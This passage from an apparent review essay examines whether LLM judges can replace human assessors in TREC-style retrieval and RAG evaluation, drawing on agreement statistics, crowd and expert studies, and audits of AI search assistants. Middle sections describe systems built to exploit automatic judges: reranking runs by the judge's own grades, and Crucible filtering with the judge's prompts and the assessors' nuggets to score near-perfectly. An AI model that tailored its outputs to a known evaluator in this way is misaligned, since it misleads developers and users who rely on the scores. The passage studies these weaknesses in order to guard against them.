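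UMBRELA's prompt contains one question, one passage and definitions of four grades. A passage gets a 0 if it has nothing to do with the question, a 1 if it is related but contains no part of an answer, a 2 if it contains an answer that may be unclear or buried, and a 3 if it is dedicated to the question and answers it. The prompt instructs the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, then reply with a single number.

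The strongest evidence for UMBRELA comes from the 2024 RAG track. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 passages from each of 77 search runs. NIST assessors assigned about 9,000 grades to the passages for 27 questions, without seeing the model's output. UMBRELA assigned about 108,000 grades to the passages for all 301 questions.

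The team then scored every run twice, once with each set of grades. Their main score was nDCG, which rewards a system for putting the best passages first. In its common form,

DCG = sum over ranks i of (grade of the passage at rank i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the system's list / DCG of the best possible order

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 when they are identical. When runs were ranked by nDCG over the first 20 passages, tau between the human and automatic rankings was 0.890, so about 5% of pairs of runs were in opposite order. When runs were ranked on a single question, tau averaged 0.553, so about 22% of pairs were in opposite order. Nugget scores show the same pattern. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgements can replace fully manual ones for ranking runs, and that adding people brought no obvious benefit.

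UMBRELA does not reproduce the assessors' individual grades nearly as well. Mohtadi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same prompt and found a weighted kappa of 0.49 with the track's official grades. Assessors gave a 0 to 52% of the passages, while UMBRELA gave a 0 to only 32%. For a question about how to dispose of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs, and the assessor gave it a 0. But assessors made mistakes too. For "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, and UMBRELA marked that document as irrelevant.

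Supporters can also point to consistency and coverage. Mohtadi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models repeated their own judgements more reliably than people did. Models can grade passages that no assessor saw. TREC assessors read only the passages that submitted runs ranked near the top, and the usual scoring treats all others as irrelevant, which penalises later systems that find different passages. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, found that assessors had graded only 76% of the top-ten passages chosen by Rank1, a recent reranker, for a 2021 TREC track, compared with 97% for an older reranker of the same size.

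The 2025 track repeated the test with longer requests and combined the grades of five models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Upadhyay and colleagues call the combined grades a reliable substitute for human ones at the level of whole runs. Their published nDCG scores for 46 runs on 22 requests give a tau of 0.92, which means the human and model grades ranked about 4% of pairs of runs in opposite order. The individual grades again agreed much less. In a separate task, teams submitted their own automatic grades on a five-point scale, and the best entries matched the assessors' grades only 30% to 34% of the time.

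### Agreement among the best systems

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected the conclusion drawn from the 2024 track. They pointed out that a high tau was not new. In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues regraded a 2021 TREC track with GPT-3.5 and reached a tau of 0.86, but still advised against giving up human assessment because systems serve people and a model's biases may be unknown.

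Their main statistical objection is that weak systems inflate tau, because any grader can tell a very poor run from a good one. Without the bottom 15 of the 75 runs they counted, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Among the 20 runs that human assessors ranked highest, it was 0.51, which means UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about a quarter of pairs differently. The assessors ranked UMBRELA's top run fifth, and UMBRELA ranked the assessors' top run sixth. The automatic grades were therefore least dependable for deciding whether a new system beats the best existing ones, which is what researchers usually want to know.

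Clarke and Dietz concede that some of the disagreement may be noise, since assessors graded only 27 questions and the 2024 study gave no error bars for individual runs. This also weakens their own objection, because good systems often have nearly equal scores, and a different set of 27 questions could have reordered them even with the same assessors. The 2025 scores are somewhat more favourable to the automatic grades. Tau was 0.81 among the top 20 runs, but it was again 0.51 among the top ten.

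Noise is probably not the whole explanation. The controlled study *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that LLM judges had limited ability to detect small differences between search systems that were statistically significant under human grades.

### Judging and ranking as one task

The deeper objection is that a relevance judge does the same task as a reranker. Both read a question and a passage and predict how useful the passage is, and the reranker then sorts the passages by its predictions. As Ian Soboroff of NIST put it, "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." If the judge's grades count as the truth, the best possible search system is the judge itself, and any system that ranks passages differently loses points, even if people would prefer its results.

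The question about electronic devices shows how the judge's grades can reverse which of two systems scores better. Suppose search finds two documents, the one on batteries and light bulbs and an invented one on recycling phones. People grade the phone document 3 and the light-bulb document 0, while the judge gives them 2 and 3. One system ranks the phone document first and the other ranks it second.

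| First result | nDCG from people's grades | nDCG from the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Light bulbs | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The system that copies the judge's mistake gets a perfect score from the judge, and the better system comes second.

Developers have good reason to build an LLM judge into their systems because it improves them. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo reordered the passages in the track's baseline run using an LLM judge's grades, and the run rose from 9th place to 4th in the human assessors' ranking. But evaluation becomes circular when the same kind of judge then scores the result.

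To see how bad this could get, Clarke and Dietz reordered every submitted run by UMBRELA's grades. They then scored the reordered runs with both UMBRELA's grades and human grades and compared the rankings. Scores based on human grades improved across the runs.

| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
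| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five runs means that the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Ten pairs of similar runs are limited evidence, though, and the drop among the top 20 is small because agreement there was already poor. The scores are stronger evidence. Twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human grades. A developer who relied on UMBRELA would conclude that there was almost nothing left to improve.

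The simulation is a worst case, because the runs used the same grades that later scored them. A real entry in the 2024 track was closer to what a competitor could do. Clarke's team designed it to exploit automatic grading. They pooled the top 20 passages from 15 of their own preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a prompt published in 2023, and then had it compare the best passages in pairs. The entry ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human assessors' grades.

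Clarke and Dietz also argue from principle that only people can supply a gold standard, because the score should measure usefulness to people. This rules out treating a model's grades as the truth, but still allows using them as a cheap estimate, provided that someone keeps checking them against people's grades. The disagreement has narrowed. Clarke co-authored the version of the UMBRELA study that appeared at a conference in 2025, and Soboroff, who had earlier argued against using language models for relevance judgements, co-authored the 2024 version.

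### Systems that know the judge's prompts or nuggets

The same weakness affects the grading of written answers. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Insider Knowledge* with Crucible, a system they built to write cited reports. Crucible drafts its own question-and-answer nuggets from the documents it retrieves, extracts sentences that answer them, and assembles the sentences into a report. The judge was Auto-ARGUE, the automatic grader from the RAGTIME track. The test used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC pilot, for which assessors had written the nuggets without help from a language model.

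The team tested Crucible with two kinds of inside information, the judge's own prompts and the assessors' nuggets. Running the prompts on each candidate sentence and dropping the sentences that failed raised the automatic citation score by 18% to 20% but usually lowered the share of nuggets covered, since a filter can only remove text. When Crucible used the assessors' nuggets instead of its own, that share rose by 44% to 59%. With both, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four of the team's measures.

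The near-perfect scores came from giving a system the assessors' nuggets, so they are weak evidence about how ordinary systems perform. They show the most that a system could gain by guessing the nuggets well. Some nuggets are easy to guess. For example, Crucible generated a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, and an assessor had written the same question. The experiment did not measure how often such matches occur, but they should be more common when a language model drafts the official nuggets, as AutoNuggetizer does, because another model working from similar documents is likely to draft similar ones.

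Filtering by the judge's prompts may also improve reports. The team read two reports on one request and could not agree on which had more relevant facts, but one member trusted the citations more in the report that used the inside information. TREC 2025 results suggest that much of the measured gain is still artificial. On the RAGTIME track, filtering raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99. On the RAG track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The two tracks set different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

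### Preference for a model's own family

Circularity can also arise without anyone copying a prompt, if models favour text or rankings produced by similar models. The evidence for this varies with the judge's task.

Language model judges strongly favour rankers built on similar models. Meng and colleagues turned eight rerankers from three families into judges. These judges agreed with assessors as well as or better than UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of comparisons, which supports the view that judging and ranking are one task. Each judge also tended to give its highest scores to its own reranker and to others in the same family. The smaller RankLLaMA judge placed its own reranker first and the larger RankLLaMA second, while the larger judge reversed that order. Judges from the two older families rated Rank1 far below their own rerankers, in some cases close to plain BM25. Balog and colleagues also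 found a significant bias towards rankers built on language models. They found no bias in judgments of AI-written text, though they call that test preliminary.

The preference is small or absent when models check an answer against its sources. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in the source passages for each question. In one case, they changed the rise in attendance after the basketball player Caitlin Clark joined the WNBA from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered from the altered passages, and about half of their answers repeated the false fact. Each model then checked every answer for errors against the original passages, without knowing which model had written it or what had changed.

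A judge that finds few errors in its own model's answers may be lenient, or the answers may be better. To separate the two, Selvam and Ghosh had all three judges read the same answers and compared the matching judge, the model that wrote the answer, with the other two. On answers that repeated the planted error, the matching judge caught it 0.5 points less often (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). The differences for individual models range from −3.8 to +6.0, but they partly reflect how strict each judge is. Gemini flagged more errors than the others in most comparisons, including on its own answers. Averaging over all three models largely removes this effect.

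The matching judge still raised an alarm 4.3 points less often than the others on answers that avoided the planted error. Selvam and Ghosh do not count this as leniency, because these answers could contain other errors that their labels did not cover. When people reviewed 25 such alarms, none proved to be a clear false alarm. But this finding could instead support the case for leniency, because if most of the alarms were right, a judge that raises fewer of them on its own model's answers is missing real errors. The effect is small in either case, and the experiment tested only the detection of factual errors, so it does not show whether a judge prefers its own model's style when choosing between two correct answers.

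### Compromises between people and models

Few researchers now argue that language models should replace human judges entirely or never be used as judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen ways in which automatic judging can mislead, with a safeguard for each. These safeguards, and those proposed by others, amount to four compromises that existing experiments can test.

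One option is to have the language model assist human assessors. In the 2024 study, Upadhyay and colleagues tried two versions of this. In both, UMBRELA first removed the passages it graded 0, which cut the assessors' reading by about 40%. In the second, the assessors also saw UMBRELA's grades for the remaining passages and could change them. Neither version brought the automatic ranking visibly closer to the human one, so the team saw no benefit. But they tested the two versions on different sets of questions, 29 in one and 30 in the other, which could have hidden a modest gain.

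Showing assessors the model's grades may bias their judgments. On single questions, average tau between UMBRELA and the assessors was 0.55 when the assessors worked alone, 0.62 when UMBRELA only filtered the passages, and 0.72 when they saw its grades. The conditions used different questions, which may explain part of the rise, but assessors also agreed with GPT-4o on citation support more often when they saw its grades. Dietz and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp effect. They suggest planting wrong grades among the model's suggestions and rewarding assessors who catch them.

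Filtering without showing the grades avoids this problem but depends on the model not discarding anything useful. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked models to highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles and compared the highlights with those of human assessors. The models did poorly when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Some judged too many articles relevant, and larger, newer ones judged too few. A strict model would be a risky filter, because no person sees what it discards. Saha and colleagues conclude that models can greatly reduce human work but cannot replace the assessors.

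A second compromise has people write the nuggets and a model match them to answers. In 2024, this brought automatic scores for single questions closer to the assessors' scores. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a similar automatic judge for a TREC track on the trustworthiness of news. Developers can use it to score later systems against the track's rubrics without new work from assessors. However, the Crucible experiment shows that human-written nuggets protect a test only while they stay secret and are hard to guess. This conflicts with reuse, which requires publishing them.

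Hiding the judge's prompt is a weaker protection, since Crucible gained much less from the prompts than from the nuggets. The Waterloo entry that came 5th under UMBRELA used an older published prompt instead of UMBRELA's, with the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so hiding UMBRELA's prompt would not have stopped it. Keeping the model secret might have helped more. Hidden prompts also make results harder for other researchers to reproduce. Dietz, Li and colleagues recommend platforms that run the evaluation blind, so that others can use the judge without seeing inside it.

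The last compromise is to use several judges, ideally leaving out any related to the system under test, or to reserve one family of models for judging. The five models used in the 2025 track ranked runs well overall, but they ranked the top ten no better than UMBRELA had ranked the top 20 a year earlier, though the tracks differed in too many ways for a direct comparison. Using several judges helps most when their errors are unrelated, but language models' errors may be related. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fröbe and colleagues whose title reports that language models agree with one another more than with human assessors. A majority vote among such models would preserve the errors they share.

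Reserving a model family for judging seems most useful when the judge grades passages or writing quality. It matters less for checking facts against a source, where Selvam and Ghosh found little self-preference. Valence, a company that sells AI coaching for employees, found that its judge gave higher scores than people did. It now uses separate models to write and to score, and calibrates the scores against human labels. Bing, the best-known commercial example of automatic judging, also still uses people. Balog and colleagues note that Microsoft regularly checks its model's labels against those of trained assessors.

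### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would need current systems and questions that no model could have seen in training. Each system would enter twice, once as its developers built it and once with an LLM judge reordering its passages. A few entries would be built to exploit the judge, like the Waterloo team's. Two assessors would independently grade the passages for every question, without seeing any model's grades.

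In their 2024 study, Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the money and time to have two people grade the same questions, so we can't tell whether a tau of 0.51 between the model's and the assessor's rankings of the top 20 runs is poor. The model would be far worse than a person if two assessors' rankings of those runs had a tau of 0.9, but about as good if they had a tau of 0.55. It could replace an assessor if it picked the same winners among the best systems as often as a second assessor did, and if this held both for systems that contain a language model judge and for those that try to exploit one.

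At the 2024 track's rate of 332 passages per question, two people who each graded every passage for 100 questions would assign about 66,000 grades, roughly seven times the fully manual work of that year. TREC's Auto-Judge track, which tests automatic judges blind and includes entries modified to exploit them, already provides part of the design. Someone would have to repeat the experiment whenever the judge changed, because companies update and retire models, and a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about its successors.

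## Whose judgement should count, and how far do people agree?

Researchers validate nugget scores, citation checks and LLM judges by comparing their results with human judgements. Those judgements depend on who the people are, what they are judging and what instructions they have. Two annotators who marked short answers to NQ-Open questions had a kappa of 0.73. People agree less on long answers, and no automatic score can agree with both annotators when they contradict each other.

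### How often people agree about long answers

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, measured agreement on 5,651 pairs of research reports. For each pair, three people from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, chose the report they preferred overall. Any two of the three chose the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected from coin tosses, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.428 overall. It was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348), followed by everyday topics (0.371). The team had kept only the two best reports for each query, so many of the choices were close.

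Agreement was lower in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-science questions. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three reports at a time, and two experts judged each pair of reports. They agreed on 55.0% of 600 pairs. Ties explain much of the gap with the other study, because these experts could declare ties, and it counted as disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement to 82.9%. But half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%, so the 82.9% probably reflects full credit for these cases. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

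Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues kept only one strong, one middling and one weak system, the experts agreed much more often. Reported agreement on other benchmarks they surveyed ranges from 68% to 84%, mostly from comparisons of three or four systems. A benchmark can therefore raise its agreement rate by including a bad system.

Asking about one quality at a time does not guarantee agreement either. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, had two expert reviewers mark 100 answers to questions about UK public-health guidance. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS 120B, marked the same answers. Each marker had the relevant passage of guidance and applied four criteria:

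| Criterion | Kappa, the two reviewers | Kappa, judge and reviewer 1 | Kappa, judge and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (adds nothing to the guidance) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness (includes all the key points) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency (reports the guidance accurately) | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

On faithfulness, the judge agreed with each reviewer at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. On factual consistency, it agreed with them barely more than chance, although the reviewers agreed moderately with each other. An error in factual consistency could mean a wrong dose or date, so Feldman and colleagues based their main conclusions on faithfulness and completeness. The estimates are imprecise because they come from only 100 answers. The kappa of 0.17, for example, has a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.37.

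### What disagreement implies for automatic scores

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. They trained a model to write rubrics, and when reports were scored with these rubrics, the scores matched the majority's choice in 65.7% of new pairs. They conclude that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

This limit depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose that experts always agree on 42.8% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two experts would then agree 0.428 + 0.572/2 = 71.4% of the time. The best possible model would be right on the pairs where experts always agree and on half of the rest, so it would also score about 71%.

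Now suppose that every pair has a better report and that each expert recognises it 82.7% of the time. Two experts agree 0.827² + 0.173² = 71.4% of the time, as before. But the majority of three experts picks the better report 92% of the time, so a model that always recognised it would score 92%.

In both cases, all three experts agree on about 57% of the pairs, close to the 57.8% that Lv and colleagues observed, so three votes per pair can't distinguish the cases. Five votes could, because all five experts would agree on 46% of pairs in the first case and 39% in the second. Until someone collects more votes, 71.4% could be the limit or far below it.

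Disagreement among experts does not explain all of an automatic judge's errors. The LLM judge that Hwang and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, close to the experts' 55.0% agreement with each other. But on the pairs where both experts agreed, it matched them on only 62.4%. The newer judges they tried did little better, agreeing with the experts on about 52% to 57% of all pairs.

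As with nugget scores, the judge agreed with people more closely on whole systems than on single answers. Tau between its rankings and the experts' was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single questions. The figure for systems rose to 0.70 when the team left out Elicit, a research assistant whose reports the experts ranked lower than the judge did.

An automatic evaluator can match human preferences closely even when nobody has checked whether people agree with each other. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its evaluator matched 69 of 80 human preferences between research reports, or 86%. One reviewer from the project team supplied all 80 preferences, and another reader's might differ. The evaluator identified none of the seven pairs that the reviewer called ties, and it matched the reviewer on only 59% of pairs when judging which report had better evidence.

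### Judgements from a crowd

Because experts are expensive, *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary paid workers could judge RAG answers. The study used 65 questions from the 2024 TREC track, each with six answers of about 250 words based on the same 20 passages. Crowd workers and GPT-4o had each written three of the answers, one as a bulleted list, one as an essay and one as a news article.

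Another 420 workers compared the answers in pairs. Five workers answered seven questions about each pair: which answer better answers the query, is easier to follow, has a more consistent style, covers more aspects, explains in more detail, makes clearer how different views fit together, and is better overall. The 47,320 judgements cost $3,673, or about 8 cents each, including fees and pilot tests.

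Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works with any number of judges. Averaged over the seven questions, alpha was only 0.19. They then used software to estimate each worker's competence and dropped roughly the least competent quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. Removing the one-fifth of pairs that had no majority on most questions raised it to 0.48. They consider that level reliable and comparable to earlier studies.

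The corrected figures overstate how much the crowd agreed. The software rates workers' competence mainly by how well their answers match everyone else's, so removing the worst workers and the disputed pairs was bound to increase agreement. Three members of the team judged 30 disputed pairs and agreed with one another no better than chance, which suggests that those answers were close in quality. But they did not check any pairs on which the crowd had agreed, so the study doesn't show whether experts would make the same choices as the crowd's majority.

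The task format made a clearer difference. When workers rated one answer at a time on a four-point scale, alpha was 0.21 even after the correction for competence, about half its level when they judged answers in pairs.

GPT-4o judged 377 of the pairs in both orders at less than half a cent per judgement. Its agreement with the crowd's corrected verdicts was close to chance on every question, with alpha between 0.00 and 0.16. When asked separately about coverage, style and logic, it tended to favour the same answer each time, while the workers distinguished between these qualities. Gienapp and colleagues tested only this model, which had also written half of the answers. In RAG-QA Arena, GPT-4 agreed better with people.

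The crowd also preferred GPT-4o's answers to the human-written ones, rating them 4.1 on average, against 3.0, on a scale from 1 to 6. The annotators in RAG-QA Arena had preferred the human-written answers, but those answers came from different writers and the annotators put truthfulness first. None of the crowd's seven questions was about whether an answer was true.

For each question, Gienapp and colleagues took the answer that people had ranked highest as the reference and ranked the other five by their similarity to it. They measured similarity with BLEU and ROUGE-L, which count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings. The correlation with the human ranking of overall quality was only 0.26 to 0.29. Even when the metrics only had to order the best and the worst answer, no correlation exceeded 0.48. The team therefore advises against reference-based evaluation.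 Their result counts against measuring similarity to a single reference text, but they did not test LLM judges that compare an answer with a gold answer or a list of nuggets.

### Near experts and deep experts

Crowd judgements may be too shallow, so Hwang and colleagues tested whether people with more knowledge judge better, using two small sets of questions. In the "near-expert" condition, four computer scientists judged reports on 20 questions close to their own field. In the "deep-expert" condition, five experts each wrote five questions on a topic they knew very well, often from their own research, and judged reports answering them. In both conditions, the experts compared reports overall and also rated each report on the four scores that the LLM judge uses. The table shows the share of pairs on which the LLM judge and the expert picked the same outcome (one report, the other or a tie).

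| What the expert judged | Judge's score | Near experts (%) | Deep experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Overall | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| Overall preference | Coverage | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| Coverage | Coverage | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| Relevance | Relevance | 43.3 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | Citation precision | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | Citation recall | 63.3 | 53.3 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can replace a near expert but not a deep one. The evidence for this is weak. The near experts judged 60 pairs and the deep experts 75, so the gap of 7.7 points in overall preference has a standard error of about 8 points. The two groups also judged different questions, and a different system replaced Elicit in the deep-expert condition.

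The two rows about coverage support a firmer conclusion. An expert's rating of coverage helps to show whether the judge measures coverage correctly, but their overall preference is almost no help. A test on citations also shows that some apparent disagreement between people and models comes from giving them different tasks. At first the experts chose which claims to check, and these were often not the claims the judge had checked. When both assessed the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision.

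Experts also differed in what they valued. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to relevance and citation recall. In a follow-up, the team showed experts the judge's reasons when they disagreed with it about relevance. Near experts often switched to the judge's view, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion.

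### Rubrics against direct comparison

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of recording expert judgement in law. They took 30 tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause, from a set that the legal AI company Harvey uses. Each task had a rubric written by lawyers. To get answers of known quality, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each task. Then 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, either scored the three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs.

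In a single comparison, lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. Pairs of rubric scores for the same answers matched the intended order 54.2% of the time, little better than chance. Pooling all the lawyers' judgements on a task widened the gap. The average correlation with the intended order was then 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics.

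The rubrics failed mainly because about three-quarters of their individual criteria gave the same points to two answers of different levels. This could be a fault of these particular rubrics, whose writers had not designed them around the qualities the team varied.

Length is a more serious problem for the comparisons. Better answers were usually longer, so lawyers might have preferred them for their length. The team rewrote the weaker answers in 300 comparisons to make them the longer ones, then asked lawyers to judge again. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without that share, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. The estimate does not prove bias, because a thorough legal answer often has to be long. But much of the result may reflect a preference for length that lawyers could form at a glance, which may also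 explain why the comparisons were fast.

Direct comparison therefore looks better for ranking answers, as it did with the crowd workers, who agreed more on pairs than on single ratings. But only ratings by criterion explain the ranking. Yang and colleagues themselves note that lawyers can audit a rubric score point by point, but not a preference.

A questionnaire with described scales is a compromise between the two, but it works only if raters interpret the scales the same way. Mangold and Hoffmann (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, developed a questionnaire with 12 items, each rated on a five-point scale with written descriptions of points 1, 3 and 5. The items include whether an answer matches what the user wanted and whether the important information stands out clearly. They tested it with two raters on four answers. One rater lowered the score for matching the question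 when an answer was factually wrong, although the item did not ask about facts.

The two raters' scores had an intraclass correlation, another agreement measure with a maximum of 1, of 0.73 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.91). The published statistics appear to treat the 12 items, not the four answers, as the things being rated. If so, the figure means that the raters gave high scores to the same items, not that they would agree on which answer is better.

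### Crowd or expert, asker or assessor

Crowd judgements are cheap enough to collect in the thousands, and most users of search tools are not experts. But the crowd study left out factual correctness and agreement with the sources, because both require a close reading of the documents. Its results therefore support using crowds to judge coverage, style and ease of reading, but do not show whether crowd workers can find a false statement in a fluent answer. To find such errors, a benchmark needs people who know the subject or who have the source and time to read it.

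Experts in different fields also want different things from a literature survey. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,000 human-written surveys in ten disciplines. Physics surveys averaged 411 equations, while computer-science surveys relied more on tables. Their benchmark gives each discipline its own rubric and weights. The weights are based on Gemini 3 Pro's preferences, though the team also compared the rubrics with the judgements of 30 specialists with PhD-level knowledge.

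The person who asked a question knows what would help them but usually does not know the right answer, whereas a specialist assessor can recognise an error but has to guess what the asker needed. Gienapp and colleagues dropped questions about clarity because TREC's topics do not describe what the searcher wanted.

Search Arena lets askers vote, and TREC employs assessors. The deep experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues were both askers and assessors, so the study can't separate the effect of writing the question from the effect of expertise. Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for testing specialist content and near experts for testing a judge that is supposed to represent general readers. This recommendation is sensible, but it means that a benchmark's designers have to state whose needs it represents before anyone can say whether its scores are right.

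### One verdict or a spread of views

Most of these studies reduce several opinions to one label. Lv and colleagues keep the majority's choice, so a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Hwang and colleagues think much of the disagreement between experts reflects what different readers want, and argue for evaluation that takes the user's context into account.

Wu and colleagues describe two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimates total spending up to 2050 and tests how the estimate changes with its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups and describes business opportunities for each. An economist might prefer the first report and a shop owner the second, but if a benchmark labels only one report as better, one of these judges is counted as mistaken. A benchmark could instead publish the share of judges who chose each report and test whether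 an automatic judge can predict that share.

Keeping every opinion means keeping some errors, such as those of the TREC assessors who overlooked a statement in a cited passage. Publishing these errors as legitimate differences of view would mislead developers. Whether to keep a split vote seems to depend on the question. If assessors disagree about whether a passage gives Taylor Swift's age as 19, the passage needs another look, because the question has one answer. A split over which of two accurate reports is more useful is worth keeping, since that question may have several answers.

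### Studies that would decide it

To tell error from real differences in taste, researchers could ask the same people to judge the same pairs again after a few weeks. People who reverse their choices are guessing or careless, while those who keep their choices but disagree with one another have different standards. Using at least five judges per pair would also show whether a limit like the 71.4% is real.

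To show how askers' judgements differ from experts', a study would need both groups to judge the same answers. Each question would come from someone who needs the answer. The askers, specialists, people from a neighbouring field and crowd workers would then compare the same pairs of answers. Some answers would contain planted errors, so the researchers would know which answer in a pair was less accurate. If crowds and askers missed most of these errors while specialists caught them, preference votes could not serve as a test of accuracy. If all four groups caught them equally often, there would be little reason to pay for specialists.

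The groups would have to be much larger than those in the study by Hwang and colleagues. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7.7 points requires about 620 independent pairs per group. The experts in that study earned $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, which yields three pairs. At that rate, 620 pairs would take about 165 hours and cost about $5,100 per group. The actual figures would be somewhat higher because pairs from the same three reports are not independent.

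Settling the dispute over rubrics and comparisons would require answers of equal length whose quality differs for a known reason, such as a missed exception in a contract. Lawyers would judge these answers with both methods, using rubrics that other lawyers had already tested to check that they separate good answers from weaker ones. Yang and colleagues have published their outputs and judgements, so anyone can start by writing better rubrics for the same 30 tasks and checking whether the gap remains.

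## Do test scores predict how answers serve people in use?

Most of the tests described so far use prepared questions under conditions that researchers control. Their defenders say that such tests are good enough for choosing between systems because every system answers the same questions, the graders know what a good answer contains, and anyone can repeat the test. They argue that a score of 70% need not mean that users get a correct answer 70% of the time, as long as the higher-scoring system is also the better one to use.

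Critics doubt that even the ranking of systems by test score carries over to everyday use. People ask about yesterday's events, and the pages a system finds change from day to day. The app on someone's phone may not behave like the version researchers test, and readers may act on a wrong answer without noticing. Much of the critics' evidence comes from field audits, in which auditors ask questions of the products the public uses and check the answers.

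### Audits of news answers

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of eight chatbots with live search, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every chatbot a passage from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Across 1,600 queries, the chatbots tended to guess when they could not identify an article, and some invented links. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones.

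The test has no human baseline, but it allows a comparison with ordinary search, because Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar kept only passages for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The chatbots therefore failed at something a person could do with Google. It is unclear how chatbots and Google compare in general, since the test left out every passage on which Google fails. The chatbots have also changed since the test, which included Grok-2 and a beta version of Grok-3. xAI has since released Grok 4.3.

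A larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran it with public broadcasters in 18 countries, using 30 questions from their audiences' searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to their own organisation. For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

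The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The table gives the percentage for each assistant, with the last three columns calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 |

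Gemini came last by a wide margin because of sourcing problems, a category that includes giving no direct source. But it had the fewest significant factual problems, although it misquoted people more often than the other assistants. A reader who only wants the facts would rank these assistants differently from one who wants to check the facts.

The raters did not assess any answers written by people, so the 45% cannot be compared with a human baseline. They also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. Project teams rechecked every significant issue, but the methodology gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed.

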